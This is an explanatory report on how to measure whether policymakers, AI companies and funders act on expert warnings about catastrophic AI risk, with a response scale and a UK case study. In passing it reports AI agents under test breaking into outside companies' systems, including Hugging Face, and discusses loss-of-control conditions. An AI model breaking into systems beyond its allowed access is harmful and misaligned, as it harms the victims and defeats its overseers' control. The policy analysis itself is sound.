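# Measuring whether policymakers and funders act on expert warnings about AI risk

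## The warnings about AI and what it means to act on them

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes very large loss of life or a lasting loss of human control, through either human misuse or the system's own behavior. The worry is about as old as the field. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and within a decade the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and people would be unable to stop them, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). For most of the time since, mainly specialists discussed the risk. In 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, well-known AI researchers and then the heads of the leading AI companies began to raise it in public, and some of them called for specific actions.

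An expert warning is a public statement by people with recognised knowledge of AI that such harm is possible and that someone should prevent it. Experts disagree widely about how likely the harm is, but nobody has to settle that dispute to find out whether the people who received the warnings did anything about them.

### The main warnings, 2023 to 2026

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, was the first of the recent warnings to reach a wide public. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause,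 labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The signatories also asked policymakers for measures including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large computing resources, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, three researchers from Google's DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The number of signatories eventually reached 31,810. Anyone could add a name online, so that number is better evidence of publicity than of expert opinion.

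Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which had a more surprising set of signatories. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, although they were the chief executives of three companies that the March letter had asked to stop. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US Congress. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May.

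The sentence has no addressee and calls for no particular action. This was deliberate. The center, also a nonprofit, wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many of their colleagues shared the concern. By that standard the statement had done most of its work once people signed it. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, came closer to a request in the press release, where he urged industry and governments to confront the risk with the same effort that countries had put into avoiding nuclear war. Even so, no one could look up whether a given ministry had complied. (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published far more specific recommendations in the journal *Science* in 2024.)

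On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued another public appeal, this time for a ban on superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described as AI vastly more capable than humans. The text, as given in the Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. It includes no test for either condition and names no addressee, though in practice only governments can impose such a ban.

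The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, and the Future of Life Institute also listed eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. Almost 65,000 people had signed within weeks, and 134,015 by August 2026. Most of them are members of the public, so the statement counts as an expert warning because of a small share of its signatories.

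In 2026, warnings came from inside the AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a staff statement of 28 July whose signatories included senior executives. Its only request is for the US government to help build the tools that would make it possible to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, and in its endorsement placed the moment for slowing down "at some point in the future" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

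On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that researchers had quit with similar warnings before, but this time two current employees backed the one who left. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

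Hubinger's number is less of an outlier than it sounds. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon had directed the complaint at the companies, but Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

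Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's own chief executive called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that summer AI agents under test had broken into the systems of outside companies. He proposed three steps, each for a different party:

1. Every leading AI company gives independent evaluators lasting access, close to that of an employee, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
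2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

Altman agreed that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. The essay was a change of position for Amodei. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalled that in January Amodei had called AI an existential risk but thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would keep developing it. Puel also judged Anthropic's commitment modest, but the first that any lab had made without waiting for others.

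A person's motive for giving a warning does not affect what they asked for or whether the addressee did it. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products look all-powerful, though Coxon denied that the posts were a marketing stunt. It is easier to suspect a chief executive of this, particularly one whose company had filed for a stock market listing in June.

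### Who can act on a warning

Experts address their warnings to governments, AI companies and grantmakers. Each has powers that the others lack, so inaction can mean something different for each.

Governments can bind companies against their will. They can fine, license and forbid, they can vote public money, and only they can make treaties. These powers are spread across different officials. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) came from lawmakers who had already sponsored state laws on the most capable AI models, and it called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". A minister or president has different powers from a legislator, and the head of a small testing agency has fewer. Governments mostly lack speed, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking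 walking tree.

AI companies control their models, so a company can delay a training run, hold back a release or give an evaluator access immediately, without a vote. It cannot make its rivals do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this difficulty: many in the industry think a slowdown may become necessary, but a lab that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. The companies also cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down, since competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit what they produce. This is why Amodei's second step needs governments. So when a company says "we would slow down if everyone did", it may be describing its position honestly or making an excuse, and an observer cannot tell which from the statement alone.

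Grantmakers are private foundations and public research agencies. They cannot compel anyone, but they can fund people who answer to neither a minister nor a company's shareholders: academics studying how to control AI systems, outside evaluators, and groups that draft legislation. Amodei's first step depends on such people, because an evaluator who depends on fees from the company being evaluated is a weaker check than one with other income. The public statements of 2023 and 2025 contained no requests to private foundations. The closest is the March letter's call for public research funding. A foundation that doubled its spending on AI safety would be acting on the warnings without having been asked, and a search limited to responses from the addressees named in the statements would miss it.

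### Acknowledgement and uptake

Suppose a minister quotes the extinction statement in a speech and announces an institute to study the danger, but gives it no budget. Someone counting speeches or institutes would record a success. They would see that very little had happened only if they looked for the money, or for the staff and tests it should have paid for.

*Acknowledgement* is saying that a warning is serious without committing money or authority or making rules. *Uptake* is a change in what an institution does, in the direction the warning asked for. Acknowledgement has some value because a legislature seldom pays to prevent a danger that its members think is silly. But it takes little effort, and an institution can keep acknowledging a warning indefinitely instead of changing what it does.

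On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day of signing, the accord was an acknowledgement accompanied by promises. It becomes uptake at any firm that then audits something it would not otherwise have audited, which may happen at some of the six and not at others.

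In September, Anthropic had only promised its evaluators access. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the company had begun working with them, which is uptake. But Anthropic's own chief executive had written the request, and a company that sets its own test tends to choose one it can pass. The same essay outlines legislation that would require embedded evaluators and put speed limits on AI that improves itself, which lawmakers are free to refuse.

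Measuring the response to a warning therefore means answering four questions in order.

1. What did the warning ask for, and of whom?
2. What did the addressee say?
3. What did the addressee do?
4. Was the warning the reason?

The first comes first because the verdict on the other three can depend on it. OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. On 28 August, as Nolan reported, it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. That goes against the pause demanded in the March 2023 letter, but it is consistent with the July statement, which called only for tools to slow down with if the need arose. Someone can also accept a warning but have reasons for rejecting the remedy, and a tally of who "took it seriously" doesn't record that. Amodei signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but now writes that a pause made little sense at the time because the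 models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them.

The second and third questions separate acknowledgement from uptake. The fourth is the hardest. The White House accord followed Amodei's essay by seventeen days, and Amodei notes that the accord advocated similar steps. It also followed the staff statement, the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation, after which public attention to AI risk surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Any of these might have led the firms to negotiate, as might their own wish for light rules that they could help to write. The order of the dates is compatible with all of these explanations.

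## A scale from acknowledgement to enforced action

Uptake ranges from hiring one adviser to fining a company, so two governments can both have "acted" on a warning but done very different amounts. Comparing them requires a scale with finer steps. Political scientists' research on how officials use knowledge helps define those steps, as does sociologists' research on why organisations adopt policies they do not carry out.

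### How officials use expert knowledge

Carol Weiss, a sociologist who had worked for years with the US government, thought that people who complained of officials ignoring research were often looking for only one kind of use. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, described seven. Later writers usually condense them to three, as in the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012):

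- Instrumental use: officials apply the research directly to a decision.
- Conceptual use: the research changes how officials understand a problem, whether or not a decision follows.
- Tactical use: officials cite the research to justify a decision they have already made, or to fend off pressure.

A minister uses a warning instrumentally when they read that AI models could help someone build a biological weapon and order tests for that capability. The use is conceptual when the warning leads a minister who thought of AI as a matter of jobs and growth to see it as a security problem too. It is tactical when a minister who was going to open a new agency anyway quotes Geoffrey Hinton at the launch.

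A less obvious form of tactical use is when officials cite ongoing research as a reason not to act yet. This matters for AI because governments have often responded to warnings by setting up a body to study the danger. Such a body may be a first step towards rules or a way to delay them, and outsiders cannot tell which when it is announced.

Conceptual use makes a response hard to measure. In a 1977 article, Weiss wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway, who quotes the line in the education magazine *Kappan*, thinks this is far more common than instrumental use. If so, a warning given in 2023 could change how civil servants think but produce a law only years later. A low score today would then accurately reflect what the government has done but understate the warning's effect.

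In 1980 the political scientists Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky arranged the possibilities as a sequence of seven stages:

1. Reception: the information reaches the official.
2. Cognition: the official reads and understands it.
3. Reference: it changes how the official sees the problem.
4. Effort: the official tries to get it into policy, even if the attempt fails.
5. Adoption: it shapes the policy itself.
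6. Implementation: the policy becomes practice.
7. Impact: the practice brings the intended benefit.

Réjean Landry, Nabil Amara and Moktar Lamari used this ladder to survey 1,129 Canadian scholars in six social sciences, from anthropology to industrial relations, about which rungs their own research had reached. Research reached higher rungs when the researchers had regular links with potential users and adapted their work for them. In a later survey of 833 Canadian government officials, they again found that links with researchers predicted use, as did the officials' own efforts to obtain research. The characteristics of the research itself explained little.

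The scholars rated their own influence, which probably inflated the results. The method also doesn't transfer well to AI warnings, because someone who signs an open letter rarely knows what happened to it inside a ministry. But the finding about links is a useful caution. An open letter to every government comes with no working relationship to any of them, so a weak response doesn't show that the warning was weak.

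### Why institutions adopt policies they do not carry out

On Knott and Wildavsky's ladder, implementation comes right after adoption, but many organisations never reach it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation in 1977. Organisations such as schools and hospitals adopt offices, plans and procedures partly because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Meeting that expectation brings legitimacy, which in turn brings money and support. If the official procedures get in the way of daily work, staff quietly keep the two apart, which sociologists call decoupling, and managers avoid inspections that would expose the difference. This can happen without anyone lying, as long as everyone assumes in good faith that everyone else is doing their job.

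A government can respond to public alarm about AI immediately by opening a new office with an impressive name, whether or not the office's staff ever test anything.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012 that decoupling comes in two forms. The first is a gap between policy and practice, where a rule exists on paper but people don't follow it. The second is a gap between practice and goal, where people follow the rule diligently but doing so does little to achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell thought the second form was becoming more common because audits and reporting duties make it harder to ignore a policy outright.

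Suppose a law requires AI companies to publish a safety plan before releasing a powerful model. If half of them publish nothing and no official enforces the law, there is a gap between policy and practice. If all of them publish long plans but no plan ever changes a release decision, there is a gap between practice and goal. An observer can find out in an afternoon which companies published no plan. Useless plans are much harder to identify, because the goal is to prevent a catastrophe and a year without one may just be luck.

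### The response level

The response level is a score from 0 to 5 for what an institution has done about a warning. The scale was built for this report from these two literatures, and nobody has yet tested whether two people scoring the same case would agree.

| Level | Decision rule | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No response | A documented search of speeches, debates and publications finds nothing | |
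| 1. Acknowledgement | Someone entitled to speak for the institution calls the danger serious | One legislator's speech |
| 2. Stated commitment | The institution names an action of its own, precisely enough for an outsider to say later whether it happened | "We are considering all options" |
| 3. Money or authority assigned | A named body has funds it can spend, or a new legal power, for this purpose | A budget request; an institute with no staff |
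| 4. Binding requirement adopted | A rule in law obliges someone to do something, with a consequence for refusing | A bill still before parliament; a voluntary accord; a power to make rules that ministers have not used |
| 5. Carried out and enforced | Outsiders can confirm that those covered comply, and the enforcer checks and acts on breaches | A company's own statement that it complies |

The scale has no levels for reception and cognition because an observer outside the institution cannot see them. The gap between policy and practice lies between levels 4 and 5. The response level measures how far an institution went, not the impact of its actions. A government can score 5 for enforcing a rule that protects nobody, so determining whether anyone is safer requires separate evidence.

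Each score applies to one request, one addressee and one date. The scorer gives the highest level whose rule the documents satisfy and, when in doubt between two levels, chooses the lower. Scores can fall. A withdrawn commitment goes back to 1, as does an institute that loses its funding.

This scale gives credit only for changes. In autumn 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the country had already effectively banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported his argument that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position". Training on licensed material is lawful, and a developer who uses unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from its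 owners, but the law does not prohibit development. Even if Narayan were right about the law, the score would be 0, because Parliament wrote the copyright rules long before these warnings and for another purpose.

The order of the levels fails in several kinds of case.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has had public money since 2023 and tests the world's most advanced models, but it has no legal power to make companies provide them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes AISI as an internationally recognised centre that is "not a regulator" and depends on companies' cooperation. Public funding without legal power puts AISI at level 3, though it probably does more to address the danger than an unenforced level 4 law would.

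A legislature can impose a duty without funding the agency meant to enforce it. This case scores 4, even though level 3 (funding) is not met. The scorer should record the missing level, because it is a good reason to expect that the case will never reach level 5 (enforcement).

Some requests need no law. The March 2023 letter, for example, asked for public funding of safety research. A government that provides all the funding has met that request at level 3 and should not lose marks for not passing a statute. Every request therefore needs a note of the level at which it is complete.

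Companies and foundations cannot legislate, so for them level 4 has to mean an obligation that an outsider can hold them to, such as a contract. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November 2026, which places it at level 3 on that request. It reaches level 4 only if it cannot end the evaluators' access at will.

The numbers are also ranks, not quantities. A minister may move from 1 to 2 with one sentence, while an agency can take years to move from 4 to 5, so an average of several scores means very little.

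### The UK's promise of binding rules

The UK shows how a score can rise and fall. The request in this case is for the government to impose binding safety rules on the developers of the most powerful AI models.

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But Sunak had said a week earlier that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", which puts the government at level 1 on the request for regulation. It was already reaching level 3 on a separate request, for public testing of models, because it launched AISI at the summit. In February 2024 ministers conceded that every country would eventually have to legislate, once it understood the risks better, but they gave no date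 or plan, so the score on regulation stayed at 1.

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 was firmer, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It named an action and the firms it would apply to. An opposition party cannot commit a government, so the score reached level 2 only when Labour took office in July. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, followed twelve days later. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the list of bills did not include one on AI. The wording was weaker but still described a recognisable action, so the score remained 2. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would come in the following year.

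The year passed without the promised AI law. Since a manifesto covers a whole parliament, this was a delay and not yet a withdrawal. Ministers did introduce a separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, which the UK government (2025) said aimed to protect public services, national security and the economy.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that he had scattered responsibility for technology policy across the government. He abolished the technology department, and *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that parts of it still had not been reassigned. This creates a practical problem for scorers, because when the department that would have written a law disappears, it becomes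 unclear whose statements about that law count.

The statements that autumn were mixed. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. At the Labour conference Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", while Burnham promised a "new global code" on AI during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 12 October Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The release also said the government would "explore" strengthening the cyber bill against AI risks, including loss of control. "Explore" and "wherever necessary" both fail the test for level 2, because no later event could show that the government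 had broken its word.

A week later, on 19 October, the government took an action that could be scored when it tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and an industry consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saw the same clause as a much bigger change that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and punish those who refused. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relies on its model.

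Smith objected that Parliament would have about one day to examine all this, which is a serious complaint about the procedure. The dispute over the clause's breadth does not affect the score yet, because on either reading the clause gives ministers a power and leaves the duties to later regulations. The clause scores 2 as a tabled amendment. It would score 3 if it became part of an Act, and 4 only once ministers had used it to oblige a developer to do something. It is also narrower than the manifesto promise, which applied to the leading developers regardless of their customers.

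The MPs' report of 18 November rules out a higher place on the scale. In it, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework" for the safety of frontier AI, four months into Burnham's government and more than two years after the King's Speech. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any law that gives the government access to models, makes companies report incidents or lets officials halt a release.

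On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea of such a law in a BBC interview. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reported that Reynolds also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. In the preceding days the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm, and Burnham had told MPs that AI had reached a tipping point. The manifesto promise goes back to 1 because the commitment was gone, even though official acknowledgement was about as strong as it had ever been. A cautious scorer might wait for the prime minister to say the same as Reynolds before lowering the score, and would score the cyber clause separately in either case.

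Reynolds's reason was that a country that regulated alone might lose access to the best models. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. There is a little evidence on the size of the risk. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. The EU has a binding AI law and the UK does not, so such a law accounts for at most a few percentage points, and other European rules may explain some of that. These delays and withheld releases give Reynolds's worry some support, but they fall far short of Britain losing access altogether. A much stricter law could have a larger effect.

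## Turning a warning into requests that can be checked

The UK's promise was fairly easy to score because the request fitted into one sentence and only one government was responsible for meeting it. Most warnings take more work, because someone has to turn the text into a list of requests before looking for a response. Each request is one specific, checkable action that the warning asks of a named addressee, and a complete entry also includes a quantity and a date.

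The 2023 extinction statement supplies none of them. A scorer could read its comparison with pandemics as a demand for budgets as large as those for pandemic preparedness, but the scorer would be adding that request. Others have already added requests. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, quotes the statement and then recommends moving the development of the most advanced AI into a secure international facility, which the statement does not mention.

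The pause letter of March 2023 has all four parts. It called for every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, starting immediately. By that autumn, anyone could check whether the labs had complied, whether or not they agreed with the request.

### Extracting the requests

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, give a scorer far more to work with. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for the second AI safety summit. It contains recommendations for governments, companies and research funders, mixed in with descriptions of the danger. Separating them takes seven steps:

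1. Copy out every sentence that asks somebody to act. The words "should", "must" and "we call on" mark most of them.
2. Split the sentences until each entry has one action. A single sentence in the paper asks regulators to mandate whistleblower protections, incident reporting, registration of the most advanced systems and monitoring of supercomputer use. A government could easily do one of these and none of the others.
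3. Name the addressee. "Governments" becomes a separate entry for each government under study.
4. Copy the quantity if the text gives one, and otherwise leave the field blank.
5. Copy the date. If there isn't one, choose a review date and label it as the scorer's own.
6. Note which harm the request is about, and the response level at which it is complete.
7. Ask a second person to do all this separately, and settle the differences before either of you looks for evidence.

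The harm field keeps irrelevant laws out of the count. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts AI laws by the harm they address, the design of the measure and the actor they target. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, and the press calls all of it "AI legislation". If the harm isn't recorded, a deepfake law could be counted as a response to a warning about extinction.

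The *Science* paper's weak point is its lack of deadlines. It uses only words like "urgently", "promptly" and "now". A company can publish a commitment within weeks while a statute may take years, so one review date for both would make governments look worse than they are.

The table turns the paper's main recommendations into indicators, which are observable evidence of whether an addressee has met a request. The dividing lines between the columns are proposals, and another scorer might draw them elsewhere.

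| Request and addressee | Met | Partly met | Unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at least one-third of the AI research budget on safety and ethical use (major tech companies, public funders) | Accounts that outsiders can check show a third or more | The share has risen since May 2024 but remains below a third | The share has not risen |
| Set up an expert oversight institution (governments) | It has technical staff, authority to act quickly and funding far above the plans of May 2024 | It has one or two of the three | It has none of them, or does not exist |
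| Mandate incident reporting (governments) | The law obliges developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents | The scheme is voluntary, or the duty covers few kinds of incident | No scheme exists |
| Protect whistleblowers (governments) | The law protects staff who report serious dangers | It protects only those who report lawbreaking | It gives them no protection |
| Register advanced systems and monitor their development (governments) | Developers must register systems and data throughout their life cycle, and officials monitor large-scale computing | Developers register only at release, or officials monitor only computing | Neither duty exists |
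| Require outside audits (governments) | Auditors have a legal right to on-site access to a model's internals from the start of development | Companies grant access voluntarily, or only shortly before release | Auditors have no access |
| Require safety cases, structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable (governments) | Developers must satisfy officials before taking high-risk steps | Developers must publish an assessment, but no official judges it | Developers have no such duty |
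| Clarify legal liability (governments) | Statute or case law makes developers answer for harms they could have foreseen and prevented | The law is clear for some of these harms | The law is unclear, or shields developers |
| Prepare to license, restrict or halt exceptionally capable systems (governments) | A named body has the powers and the staff to use them | It has some of the powers, or lacks the staff | No body has the powers |
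| Adopt rules that tighten automatically at capability milestones (governments) | A test result triggers stricter duties without a new decision | A test result triggers only a review | No rule refers to capabilities |
| Publish "if-then" commitments (major AI companies) | The company names dangerous capabilities and the measure each would trigger, and outsiders scrutinise the plan | The plan is vague, or nobody outside scrutinises it | The company has no plan |

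When evidence is missing, the entry should be "unknown". For example, a company that keeps its research budget secret may be spending a third of it on safety, though this is unlikely.

The one-third figure is the only numerical target in the list, but it is still hard to apply. Bengio and colleagues call on addressees to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" towards nine listed research challenges and towards "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The nine include reducing bias and making models behave predictably in new situations. Customers pay for predictable models, so a company could reach the target partly by relabelling ordinary product work. The paper also describes a third as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, but capabilities would get twice as much if they received the rest of the budget. A scorer should hold addressees to the stated third and report two shares,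 one for everything on the paper's list and one for work on catastrophic risk alone.

Funding for oversight bodies has the opposite problem. The request is for "far greater" funding than almost any government then planned, with no number. The University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The paper contains no request to match the FDA's budget, so a scorer shouldn't enter $6.7 billion as the target. The $10 million is more useful, as a baseline for measuring any increase.

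The request about licensing and halting is that governments be ready to do both. A government could meet it by holding powers it has never used, so the request is fully met at level 3 of the response scale, where a named body has money or authority. It does not require level 4, where a rule binds developers.

### What to measure the response against

Suppose that a company spent 2 percent of its AI research budget on safety before the *Science* paper appeared. It then promised 10 percent and now spends 8. Suppose also that customers' demand for reliable models would have pushed the share to 5 percent with no warning at all. These are invented numbers, but they show how much depends on the baseline:

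- Measured against full compliance, the company is about a quarter of the way to one-third.
- Measured against its promise, it has delivered four-fifths.
- Measured against what it would have done anyway, it has covered 3 of the 28 percentage points between 5 percent and a third, or about a tenth.

Full compliance is the same standard for every addressee, and nobody can lower it by promising little, but an extravagant request makes every response look weak. The promise baseline is a good test of whether an institution keeps its word, but it favours institutions that promise little. A rival that promised 3 percent and spent 4 would score higher than this company.

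Most people want to know something close to how the addressee's actions differed from what it would have done without the warning. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so the usual substitutes are the trend before the warning and the behaviour of a similar institution that the warning did not reach. Assuming that the addressee's old practices would have continued unchanged means counting every later change as a response. In the example, that would attribute 6 points of extra spending to the warning, when it produced 3.

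It makes sense to record progress towards full compliance for every request, because this requires no guess about motives, and to record any promise made in response. An estimate of what would have happened without the warning belongs in a separate column, with its assumptions stated, because it addresses whether the warning caused the action.

### What the experts disagree about

How to interpret a low score depends on whether experts broadly support the request or many of them think it is a mistake. Some experts disagree about the danger, and others about the remedy.

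The largest recent exercise on the dangers of AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led survey. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 79 percent completed all three rounds, held from September to November 2025. For each risk in their own field, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming that institutions would add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts.

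On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome without new safeguards above 10 percent for 18 of 24 risks. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, they put it at 21.5 percent, or 12 percent with pragmatic efforts. Even with those efforts, five risks stayed above 10 percent.

The numbers should be discounted somewhat. "Catastrophic" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Some participants volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, though for a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths in one case. The panel disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. Even so, an official who says that experts see no serious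 danger is wrong about this group. Officials also could not use the survey to defend any particular law, because nobody asked the participants which measures would work.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), from the US research institute RAND, asked 24 US experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The experts thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. They thought mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising, although the *Science* paper recommends all three.

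The panel was small, though, and it met in January and February 2025, before the events that changed the debate in 2026. Its ratings cover both feasibility and desirability, and the experts thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. That forecast gives a campaigner a fair reason to try something else first, but it is a poor reason for a member of Congress to vote no, because it is largely about how Congress will vote.

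A complaint about tone can look like a third kind of disagreement. On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts, published a brief on that summer's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's announcement of the brief, quotes co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal they did not intend, can pursue that goal and works in surroundings that do not stop it. All three conditions had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as reassuring.

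On the same day, several members cautioned against apocalyptic language at an event in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, asked about recent public warnings, particularly Jacob Coxon's, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate. The members were speaking for themselves, about language, so China's *Global Times* was wrong to headline Chen's (2026) report *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (UN experts refute the AI "doomsday theory"). An official who quotes the members to turn down incident reporting is also misusing their remarks.

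The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They oppose policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licensing, because they think such limits are nearly impossible to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies. They prefer policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first aligning it.

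The two sides are unlikely to settle this soon, but they agree more on measures than on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protections, transparency duties, more research on risks and more technical expertise in government, whichever forecast turns out right. Most of these are also in the *Science* paper. A scorer should therefore mark each request as disputed or broadly agreed, because someone who accepts the normal-technology argument has a reason to reject licensing but not incident reporting.

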